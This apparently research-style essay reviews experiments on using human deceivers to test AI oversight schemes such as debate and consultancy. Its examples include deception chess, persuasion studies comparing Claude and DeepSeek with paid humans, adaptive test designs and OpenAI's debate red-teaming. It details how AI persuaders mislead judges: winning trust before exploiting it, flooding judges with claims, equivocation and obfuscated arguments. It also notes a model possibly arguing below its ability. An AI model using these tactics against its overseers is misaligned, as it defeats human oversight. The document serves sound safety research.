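When skilled people replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose by 6 points in debate and fell by 6 points in consultancy. Neither change was statistically significant. The two changes differ by 12 points, but with this many sessions the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points, even if every session is treated as independent. On overall accuracy alone, the difference could be due to chance.

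People who argued for the false answer deceived judges about three times as often as GPT-4 did, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Overall accuracy partly obscured this difference because judges also rejected fewer true answers from people than from GPT-4. There is therefore good evidence that a skilled liar is dangerous in consultancy, but much weaker evidence that skill makes debate more accurate.

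Replacing GPT-4 with people also changed more than skill. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the people did, and in debates 35% of what it quoted had already appeared. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar, so the people may have been more willing to deceive.

The error analysis doesn't settle the matter. If honest debaters improve, they should cause fewer errors, but dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues say there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never found or gave up on too early. If so, the judges' high accuracy could be partly due to weak dishonest debating.

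A better test would vary only the persuaders' skill. According to a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers who did this with AI persuaders found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. With consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants improved, but the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so almost any improvement in a dishonest consultant would have made the judge less accurate. The talk also mentions work at DeepMind in which debate did not help weaker model judges on tasks without a hidden text.

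The comparison between human debate and human consultancy has its own weakness, because Michael and colleagues did not assign sessions to the formats at random throughout the study. They collected data from February to August 2023, introducing consultancy in June and AI persuaders in July, and the mix of participants changed over those months. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced at debate but still learning to handle consultancy.

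The direction of this bias is unclear. Judges new to consultancy would make it look worse, while consultants new to deceiving without an opponent would make it look better. Debate still did better in a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges (*p* = 0.0487), but the model couldn't remove the effect of the judges' experience or of changes among the persuaders.

In the feedback sessions, participants discussed what had gone wrong in earlier sessions, and judges learned to ask for passages from parts of the story that a consultant had not quoted. Any participant could be a consultant the next day, so deceivers also learned what judges would ask for. This made the test more adaptive than its design required, but nobody measured how much either side gained.

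### Deception chess

In 2023, volunteers tried a different version of the problem using chess. A weak player faced an opponent who was too strong for them but weaker than their three advisers. One adviser wanted the player to win and the other two wanted them to lose, but the player did not know which adviser wanted them to win. The game ended in a win or a loss, and a chess program could check individual moves afterwards.

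*Deception Chess*, the organizer's account of the first game, gives rough ratings of 800 to 900 for the player, 1500 to 1600 for the advisers and 1200 to 1300 for the computer opponent. The player won but thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging moves rather than people, and found it much easier to recognize a good move than to think of one.

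The two liars did not test the player much. They mostly recommended good moves early on to win his trust, and the computer opponent's position collapsed before the more trusted liar could exploit that trust. That liar once talked the player out of a queen move by making up a worry that the queen would get trapped. Analysis after the game showed that the worry was justified and the move would have been a serious mistake. The honest adviser recommended a strong move that looked like a sacrifice, and the player refused it out of suspicion.

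In the second game, a newcomer to chess had advisers rated about 1900 on a popular chess site. He lost, and his decisive mistake, made with time running out, was a capture that one of the liars recommended and the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. Afterwards the player said he was sure that the adviser who recommended it had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when he learned there were two, he correctly identified the other with 90% confidence.

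One player won while trusting a liar, and the other lost despite identifying both. Scoring judges only on who they thought was lying would have ranked the loser above the winner, which is the wrong order, at least if a defense is meant to help people make good decisions.

The organizer noticed that the advisers in the second game could hardly discuss more than one or two moves ahead. A strong player justifies a move by going through the possible replies and the replies to those, which the newcomer could not follow. The advisers fell back on general strategic ideas, which helped the liars as much as the honest adviser. One participant in the online discussion concluded that debate must fail once the gap in ability is large enough, because the weaker player cannot follow the details that make a move right. The debates about stories avoided this difficulty because their judges, though they lacked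 information, could understand any passage once they saw it.

Others blamed the loss on the short time limit and the newcomer's trouble with chess notation. But someone supervising a more capable system may also be confused and short of time, and an honest adviser who cannot overcome that is not much help. Two games are too few to decide between these views, and the organizer never ran a third. Neither player played a comparison game alone or with only honest advice, so nobody knows how much harm the liars did. One suggestion was to replace whole games with single positions in which strong players agree on the best move and weak players don't. This would produce many more decisions per hour and stop the player from identifying the liars by how their earlier advice had turned out.

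### Paying senders when people believe them

Experimental economists usually pay people according to the game's outcome, which gives liars a clearer motive than a leaderboard does. In *How private is private information* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016), 310 students played buyers and sellers. Each seller drew a red or a black card and had ten seconds to recommend a color to a buyer who could not see it. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, whatever the card's color. The buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's actual color.

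Belot and van de Ven did not tell sellers to lie, but sellers with a black card still recommended red about 89% of the time, and those with a red card almost always did. When a seller recommended red, buyers chose it 62% of the time if the card was red and 50% of the time if it was black, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling true recommendations from lies.

In half of the rounds, buyers had another 90 seconds to question the seller, which made almost no difference. In a version that used only cards, the gap between true and false recommendations was 10 points without questions and 9 points with them. In a version about holiday packages, it was 14 points in both cases. Free questioning had no measurable static benefit here, so there was no benefit for adaptation to reduce.

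Sellers who did well in one half of the experiment tended to do well in the other (a correlation of 0.235), and among sellers with a black card, there were more very successful and very unsuccessful liars than chance would produce. An average over all liars therefore understates what the best of them could do, which supports Irving and Askell's advice to select debaters who win. Buyers' accuracy in one half did not predict their accuracy in the other (a correlation of 0.018), so the results do not help an experimenter who hopes to select good judges.

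The experiment lacked other features of a good stand-in study. The sellers were not chosen for their skill and knew only one fact that the buyers did not. They got no feedback until the end, and their success rate showed no trend over the rounds. They also spoke face to face with buyers, so part of the buyers' small advantage may have come from voices and expressions, which are absent from written arguments.

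Liars can also misjudge their own chances. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded one true and one false video about the news, with a reward for being believed in both. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67% of the time and the false ones 51% of the time, but viewers were not much better than chance at telling them apart. Liars who underestimate how convincing they are may give up on a strategy that would have worked. Experimenters can correct this by telling them how earlier judges decided.

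### Pay, roles and timing

Paying for each deceived judge suits a test of false acceptance better than the debaters' logarithmic score does. Suppose ten judges each start by giving a false answer a 10% chance. One argument raises all ten to 40%, and another raises one judge to 90% and leaves the rest at 10%. Under the logarithmic score, the first argument scores higher, averaging −1.32 against −3.00. Under pay per deceived judge, the first argument earns nothing and the second earns one payment. The logarithmic score may still be useful for practice, because it shows a deceiver which arguments are moving judges toward the false answer before any of them succeeds.

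Honest persuaders need to be paid as much for being believed as deceivers are. If only deceivers can earn a bonus, they will work harder, and the defense will look weaker than it is. Judges might also learn to treat effort as a sign of lying. In the debate experiment, nearly half of the errors involved an honest debater who had missed evidence, so careless honest persuaders could easily account for much of a defense's measured failure. Belot and van de Ven's sellers earned €20 if their recommendation of red was believed, whether or not it was true. But the sellers could choose whether to lie, and the 11% who told the truth about a black card may have been the worst liars. Assigning the answers at random prevents this self-selection.

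The assignment then has to stay hidden. In the first chess game, someone outside the game assigned the roles and told each adviser privately. Michael and colleagues hid participants' identities until everyone had filled out a survey after the debate, which matters in a group of 19 people who could learn to recognize one another's habits. Judges should still know how many persuaders may be lying, or how likely lying is, and the experimenter should check that they understand this, since the second chess player did not.

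Judges can also identify the liar from slow replies, since inventing a plausible case usually takes longer than reporting a true one. In the debates, the judge saw neither side's latest speech until both had arrived. A consultancy has only one speaker, so an experimenter would have to release every reply after the same fixed time. Showing judges a finished transcript also hides delays, but then they can't ask questions.

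Judges can deliberately create clues that a person is lying. In a game that Irving and Askell devised, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. A judge could catch a human liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because few people can invent details that fast. A model might be able to, so questioning under time pressure could work very well against human stand-ins but fail against the models they represent.

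## Whether paid humans are still strong enough to stand in for AI

When Michael and colleagues ran their consultancies in 2023, people were much better liars than GPT-4, so a defense that held against those people had been tested against the stronger opponent. Since then, two large sets of experiments have compared newer models with paid people, and the models have usually done better. If they are also better at getting judges to accept false answers, a defense could hold against everyone an experimenter hires and still fail against a model.

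### A quiz with advisers who may be lying

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 were judges, who each answered ten two-option questions. Of these, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or incorrect answer. Judges knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful input.

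Judges working alone got 70% of the questions right. Truthful persuaders raised their accuracy to 78% if they were human and 82% if they were Claude. Deceptive humans lowered it to 62% and deceptive Claude lowered it to 55%, drops of about 8 and 15 points.

A follow-up with 559 more people used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Its quiz replaced forecasts of events two weeks away with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Judges were 8.3 points more accurate than judges working alone on the same quiz when DeepSeek argued for the truth, and 17.5 points less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders in the first experiment, using only the kinds of question that appeared in both quizzes.

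| Persuader | Judges who accepted a true answer | Judges who accepted a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 89.8% | 28.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% |

Claude's lead over people was significant for both true and false answers, while DeepSeek's was significant only for false ones. DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing judges in two separate experiments. The models may have had a larger lead on false answers partly because judges already knew many of the right answers, which left honest persuaders little to add.

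The human persuaders were ordinary members of an online panel. They earned £5 for taking part, and the 50 most persuasive, about one in seven, got another £10. They wrote an average of 14 words per chat, compared with 70 for Claude and 51 for DeepSeek. They were not the practiced debaters that Irving and Askell had in mind. The quiz shows that two models, both now old, could lie more persuasively than people who were not trying very hard.

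The models' advantage also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, judges followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed people, but this lead fell by about a point per question, which would leave 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, which would leave it with no lead by the tenth. People were as persuasive at the end as at the beginning.

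For both models, the decline was significant only when they argued for false answers. Nobody told judges the correct answers during the quiz, but some questions were so easy that judges could spot a lie. One asked whether Orwell or Orchard wrote *1984*. Judges who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it afterwards followed Claude 60.5% of the time, against 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues are probably right that people learned to discount the model. Such judges may just be harder to persuade, but judges paired with humans showed no similar drop.

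That learning depends on judges being able to catch some of the lies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used harder two-option questions, on which people working alone averaged 47%. Participants discussed five questions with an adviser. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust a consistently wrong model less than a consistently right one. Those who got no feedback didn't, and the consistently wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time. If judges can't check the answers, experimenters should therefore not expect them to lose trust in a deceptive model over time.

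### A tournament, debating champions and coaching

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, looked for much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had instructions to persuade mainly by providing information.

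To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round elimination tournament. Over three weeks, 1,154 online workers tried to persuade 2,634 others in 9,475 conversations, and the researchers invited about the top tenth of the persuaders to the first experiment. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about, so they could choose the ones they expected to argue best.

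The four best performers in each of these groups won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging £8 to £10 per conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 |
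| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the other rows use an average over several experiments.

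Averages could hide a few people who were better than the models, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The best of them, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI average.

The median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from the same firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a model increased it by 21.3 pence.

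The coaching was an unusually thorough attempt to improve human persuaders. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters used a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, and look up how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript.

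After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. Even a gain at the top of that interval would not have closed the gap. No uncoached debaters came back for comparison, so the estimate also includes any gain from having done the task before.

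### What people could not copy

Before coaching, the debaters' messages averaged about 54 words, and they took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, and it replied in under a second. At their own pace, the debaters would need more than eight minutes to write a message that long, and the typical conversation lasted only 14 minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed. Its messages averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds to arrive. This version tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6) and did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI. Since the restriction changed both length and speed, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

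More text leaves room for more claims, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of humans and models, those that made more claims were also more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The people being persuaded were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their judgments of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to the number of inaccurate claims the partner made (a correlation of 0.05).

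This should worry a judge who must check claims one at a time, but the number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive the debaters were. If the 1.6 claims added by coaching were a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive on average.

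In the quiz, however, Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and that these words statistically accounted for part of its advantage. In the policy conversations, the AI used fewer of these words than people did and was still more persuasive. An experimenter who gave human deceivers a list of confident words would probably be copying the wrong feature of the AI.

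An experiment's rules can control the volume of text. Michael and colleagues limited the length of their debates, so a faster writer couldn't overwhelm the judge with text. People may still be reasonable stand-ins for AI in a format like that. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 formal six-turn debates between 20 experienced debaters and a Llama model from Meta. The model won 51.2% of them, which is close to a tie, though this study used a different model and had independent raters score the debates.

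Limiting the AI's length and speed might protect human judges, since it cut the AI's effect by almost a third. But the limit would help judges only if it weakened false arguments more than true ones, and that can't be tested with arguments about policy positions.

### Choosing, preparing and paying stand-ins

Tournament winners moved people 2.5 points more than random laypeople did. Selection doesn't account for all of that difference, because the winners also had twice the hourly pay, a bonus for each conversation and four days' notice. Selection is also expensive. If the tournament's conversations lasted about 14 minutes, like those in the first experiment, paying the people being persuaded at £12 an hour would alone have cost about £26,500.

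Recruiting people who have already competed for years may be cheaper than running a tournament. The debaters did slightly better than the tournament winners, and their results differed too little for the statistical model to detect any variation in skill. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, so real differences may have gone unnoticed, but a further tournament among them would probably have gained little.

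These results concern persuasion in general, but a test of a defense needs people who are good at arguing for false answers. A tournament to find them should use questions with known answers and promote those who get the most false answers accepted, since someone who wins mainly when assigned the truth may be a poor liar. The winners then need to be retested with new judges, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, because some will have advanced by luck.

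The preparation should include feedback from the start. Before the coaching, the debaters each held about five practice conversations without learning how persuasive they had been, and tournament entrants learned only whether they had advanced. Their results therefore show what talented people can do with little feedback. For a test of a defense, the most useful feedback would be the verdicts of judges who are using that defense. Advice from a model that has only argued with undefended people could teach deceivers habits that the defense is good at catching.

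A high hourly wage doesn't seem to make up for lacking the right skill. The canvassers earned more than four times as much per hour as the debaters and were, if anything, less persuasive, although the experimenters did not vary pay at random. A few large prizes also don't give much motivation to a persuader who expects to finish in the middle, whereas a payment for each deceived judge gives everyone a reason to keep trying.

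### Giving deceivers a model to write with

If people lose mainly because they can't write fast enough, an experimenter can let a model do the writing. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately prevented this by disabling copying and pasting for everyone. Persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply. These rules allowed a clean comparison between people and AI, but real deceivers would not follow them, and the researchers acknowledge that the rules may have slowed people down.

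In a mixed team, a model could draft several replies while the person chooses which to send, corrects mistakes the judge might notice, and changes strategy when the judge becomes suspicious. The person could spend the time saved by not typing 300 words reading the judge's questions. A team member could also study earlier verdicts between sessions. This seems a better use of skilled people than training them to type more claims.

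It is unknown whether such teams would beat a model working alone. People might reject the model's good drafts or slow the exchange without improving it. A test would therefore need three kinds of deceiver (people alone, a model alone, and people with the model), all facing judges with the same defense. Without the model-only group, an experimenter could not tell whether the people had contributed anything. Honest persuaders would need the same drafting help as the deceivers.

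The experimenter also has to confirm that the model really argues for the false answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 misled judges in the quiz, but a newer model might refuse or argue less persuasively than it could, as GPT-4 may have done in 2023. A weak draft could then make the defense look strong.

### Do these results rank deceivers?

Human stand-ins may now give only a lower bound on the threat. Someone who wants a false answer accepted will hire people or use a model, whichever works better. If paid deceivers still fool 20% of judges who use a defense, the best available attack succeeds at least that often, and perhaps much more often.

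The experiment by Jones and colleagues gives this reading some support for questions with right answers. When participants received feedback, they followed a model's advice 83% of the time and a human's 65%. The models also gained more trust than the humans did from having been right before, which a deceiver could exploit by being honest at first.

The bound is less secure when the only possible deceiver is a supervised model, which can't hire people. People might find a trick that the model would miss, in which case a human test would overstate the danger.

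The other reading is that the largest of these studies didn't measure deception. The policy positions had no correct answer, nobody had to argue for a falsehood, and the people being persuaded had no defense. A persuader could do well by listing true facts in favor of a reasonable policy. Hiding the one passage in a story that gives the answer away is a different skill, and a model that beats debating champions at arguing for a policy may not beat them at hiding the passage. Earlier research also gives reason for caution. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and humans, and results that varied a great deal from study to study.

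This objection applies to the policy conversations but only partly to the quiz, where persuaders did have to defend false answers, and Claude's lead over people was larger for those than for true ones. But the human persuaders in the quiz were not skilled, and the judges had no defense. Neither study tested expert human deceivers and current models against the same defense.

The second reading is right about what the policy conversations measured, but it doesn't justify testing a defense only on people. There is now enough evidence of models persuading better than people, at least in open-ended chat, to expect anyone who relies on a human-only test to explain why the ranking would differ in their setting. A strict length limit might be a good explanation, but the humans' skill or pay would not be, since champions offered £1,000 prizes still lost.

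Whichever of people or a model deceives judges more often when the judges have no defense may not do so once they have one. Suppose that without a defense, judges accept 35% of people's false answers and 45% of a model's. Telling judges to ignore any claim without a checked quotation might reduce the model's rate to 20%, because most of its claims would no longer count. People who had relied on a single misleading quotation might still succeed 30% of the time, which would make them the harder test. Another defense could have the opposite effect. Experimenters who can afford it should therefore test the defended judges against both people and the model, and report the higher rate of false acceptance.

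## Persuaders who learn the defense over several rounds

Persuaders and judges both kept learning in the debates about stories that Michael and colleagues ran, but no group of persuaders practiced without feedback, so the results can't show whether the deceivers learned anything about beating debate in particular. A multi-round test can show this by giving persuaders feedback on a set number of attempts and then testing them with new judges and questions.

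### The design step by step

Suppose an experimenter wants to test a decision rule for written arguments.

1. Persuaders write their first arguments without knowing about the rule. On each question, chance decides whether they argue for the true or the false answer. Some judges use the rule and others don't, which makes this round a static test.
2. The experimenter randomly divides the persuaders into two groups. One group learns how the judges with the rule decided, and the other learns nothing.
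3. Both groups write new arguments. New judges with the rule decide on those of the first group, which gets feedback again.
4. Step 3 repeats until the persuaders have used up their adaptation budget.
5. Both groups write final arguments on questions that nobody has practiced on. Held-out judges decide on them, half with the rule and half without.

The experimenter could also describe the rule to all the persuaders after the first round. The later rounds would then show how much feedback helps persuaders who have already been told the rule.

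Feedback to the persuader can consist of the judges' verdicts alone or also include their confidence and reasons. Verdicts alone are noisy. Suppose five judges read each of two false arguments, one that would fool 50% of judges and one that would fool 30%. The more persuasive argument will fool more of its five readers only 64% of the time. The two will tie 20% of the time, and the weaker one will come out ahead 16% of the time. A persuader with so few verdicts will often drop a good approach or keep a bad one.

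Confidence ratings help persuaders because they show when an argument moved judges without changing their verdict. Judges' reasons can identify the sentence that exposed the lie, but they can also mislead, since judges may not know what decided their verdict. The right feedback to give persuaders depends on the threat being studied. A fraudster usually sees only whether the target paid, so giving verdicts alone matches that situation. Detailed feedback shows how much worse judges could do if a deceiver can question the people it failed to fool.

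Using new judges in every round keeps the judges' experience constant. If the same judges return and learn the correct answers, they may become harder to fool, as judges did with Claude during the ten-question quiz. A steady rate of false acceptance could then mean that neither side had improved or that both had improved equally. An experimenter studying a permanent team of reviewers can add a group of returning judges and still use the new judges to measure how much the persuaders improved.

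The questions have to change for a similar reason. Someone who rewrites the same argument five times will learn which wrong reading of that question tempts people, and that knowledge may be useless on the next question. But if the question changes every round, an argument may fail only because its question was easy. Persuaders could therefore revise each practice argument once or twice before moving to a new question, as long as the final questions are new to everyone.

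### Why some persuaders should practice without feedback

People get better at arguing just by doing it. The second group helps to separate this improvement from learning the defense, as an invented example shows. The figures in the example are rates of false acceptance.

| Deceivers' arguments | Judges without the rule | Judges with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 40% | 20% |
| After practice without feedback | 46% | 26% |
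| After practice with feedback | 50% | 38% |

Among judges with the rule, false acceptance rose from 20% to 38% when deceivers received feedback. About 8 of those 18 points can be attributed to deceivers learning the rule. Practice alone accounts for 6 points. Feedback added the other 12, but it also added 4 among judges without the rule, presumably because it taught deceivers something about people in general. An experimenter who had only the feedback group and the judges with the rule might attribute all 18 points to learning the rule. The experimenter would also need the same table for true answers.

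In *Creative Persuasion*, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018) ran an experiment similar to the practice-only group, though for a different purpose. They paid 105 online workers to write eight phishing emails each. Each writer began with a real phishing email as a template and could then revise the last attempt or start afresh. After every email, the writers earned points for how much text they had changed, to represent getting past a spam filter. They could also win a single prize of 2,000 points, worth $2, for persuading recipients.

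At that stage, the emails had no recipients. Any writer who changed at least 50 characters could win the prize in a random draw, with better odds in later rounds. Beyond meeting that minimum, the text of the email did not affect the result, though a writer who won might conclude that it had been convincing.

Afterwards, 340 other people sorted a fictional office manager's inbox, which held ten of these emails and ten harmless ones. For each message, they could reply at once, flag it, leave it, delete it, or delete it and block the sender. Five people saw each phishing email. The instructions did not mention phishing, because people who know they are looking for it tend to raise more false alarms.

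Writers who kept to a few strategies were more persuasive than those who tried many. The amount of rewriting made no detectable difference. Emails that reported a problem or claimed a shared interest did better than those that offered a deal. These results rely on the writers' own descriptions of their strategies. The number of strategies and two measures of creativity together explained only 11% of the variation in persuasiveness.

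Deceivers who face a defense might benefit from trying new strategies if they see real verdicts. The writers in Rajivan and Gonzalez's study had no way of finding out whether a new strategy worked better than the old one, so experimenting could only hurt their results. The study therefore doesn't show that deceivers should stick to one approach against a defense. The recipients also had no defense for the writers to learn. Rajivan and Gonzalez averaged each writer's results over all the qualifying emails, so the averages can't show whether writers improved with practice.

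Writers who won the random prize early made more changes to their later emails, which suggests that success motivates people even when it carries no information. Persuaders who practice without feedback get neither the information nor the encouragement. An experimenter could pay them random bonuses that match the feedback group's average earnings, and tell them that the bonuses are random. The two groups would then differ mainly in what they know.

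### Ten rewrites against a classifier

In Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, the persuaders received real feedback from a text classifier rather than a human judge. The classifier was trained on about 4,500 true and invented stories. People recruited online and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote stories to change the classifier's verdict, sometimes from lie to truth and sometimes from truth to lie. They had up to ten attempts per story. After each attempt, they saw the classifier's verdict and confidence for that version and all earlier ones, and they stopped once the verdict changed.

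The study measures the classifier's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen lie. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Before the rewriting, the AUC was 0.86.

| Who rewrote the stories | AUC afterwards | Lies that passed as truths | Truths that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|---|
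| People | 0.59 | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.77 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

People lowered the AUC far more than Llama did, but Llama got nine lies in ten accepted, while people got only about half accepted. The two measures give different rankings because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every true story scores 95 and every rewritten lie scores 60. The AUC is a perfect 1, but a classifier that accepts everything above 50 will accept all the lies. Llama's rewrites raised most lies above the cutoff, but many still scored below the true stories. Llama also failed almost completely at making truths look false, so the true stories stayed at the top. People raised the scores of lies and lowered those of true stories, which mixed up the order. The share of lies accepted is the more relevant measure when the concern is false acceptance.

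The starting AUC of 0.86 seems to describe all 505 stories in the test set, but the rewriters worked only on stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. Among those, every true story outscored every lie, so the AUC started at 1 and fell further than a comparison with 0.86 suggests. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because scores chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again.

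A rewriter could cheat by telling a different story. To check for this, Pfründer and colleagues asked 349 other people how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's versions fitted the summaries about as well as the originals did. The human versions fitted less well, so the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human sequences, nearly a quarter of those that remained after attention checks. An experiment with human judges needs a similar check, because a deceiver who swaps a false claim for a milder, true one has not got the false claim accepted.

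One comparison in the study helps show whether the feedback taught the rewriters anything. When the researchers asked Llama only to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true after a single rewrite. When they asked it to fool the classifier, 53.8% passed on the first attempt. Paraphrasing alone was therefore enough for about two-thirds of Llama's initial success.

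The rise from 53.8% on the first attempt to 90.6% within ten is harder to interpret. Of the lies that the classifier still caught after one rewrite, about 80% got through within the next nine. A 16% chance of success on each of those attempts would produce the same result without any learning. Testing for learning would again require a practice-only group, in which rewriters make ten versions without seeing any scores and the experimenter records whether any version passes. The experiment did not include one.

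Pfründer and colleagues suggest testing human attackers against human judges in future work. The outcome is hard to predict from these results, because when Kleinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite lies to fool a classifier, the rewritten lies did not fool readers who used the detail rule.

### Breaking and repairing debate at OpenAI

The longest record of people repeatedly attacking a human-side defense comes from Barnes and colleagues, a small team at OpenAI, in 2019 and 2020. The team ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and repeated the process. If a set of rules seemed to work, the team planned to attack it harder, with more debates, more difficult questions and perhaps a bounty for breaking it. The team wanted judges to identify the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and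 decide.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team looked for questions that the debaters understood well but that still confused attentive judges. It had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies because videos clearly showed how a slinky behaves, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation.

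The team first planned a conventional experiment comparing the accuracy of crowdworkers who read finished debates with that of people who read nothing or only one side's explanation. Many crowdworkers rushed, but the debates still did not work reliably when the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour judging. Because failures were so easy to find, the researchers saw little point in measuring small differences in accuracy and concentrated on improving the debate rules.

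At first, the dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team responded with a structured format. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims and raised objections to the other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and the debate kept narrowing in this way until it reached a claim narrow enough for the judge to decide. Whoever won that last round won the debate.

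Short claims were easy to misuse. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that does not make water spill. Water would spill if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it does not. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and the honest debater could not explain this clearly in 250 characters.

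The team fixed this by adding cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the claim was made. The copy does not know which step is now in dispute, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the step that the answer makes false, and otherwise shows the judge the contradiction. Because people cannot be copied, the team proposed giving human debaters a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

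*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reports that the team also began to screen judges. Candidates had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who thought carefully but still needed the debate.

Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and an experiment that ended there would have had an encouraging result. The next attack used arguments too large for either debater to check. Barnes found an example while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She argued for the false answer using the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine. But she could not find the mistake, and under the rules an argument stood unless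 the opponent could show where it failed.

This history is good evidence that each early version of debate could fail, because one repeatable way of cheating is enough to show that. It is much weaker evidence of how often judges would be fooled, because the write-ups describe tactics and repairs but do not give accuracy rates for the successive rules. Team members did much of the testing, and they had helped design the rules they then tried to break. They may have found weaknesses faster than outsiders would, but they may also have shared the same blind spots.

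### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano called the last failure the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which both sides know that something is wrong but neither knows where. They illustrate it with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, has any prime factors other than itself.

Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest debater reports the result of such a test and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some value and claims that the number has no prime factors below it and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing where the factors are. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say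 the same about the honest proof.

Breaking the argument into smaller steps doesn't help the judge. Barnes and Christiano work through a version in pure logic, in which each split doubles the number of claims but still leaves exactly one false. After ten splits there are 1,024 claims. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one, and otherwise the argument looks just like an honest one.

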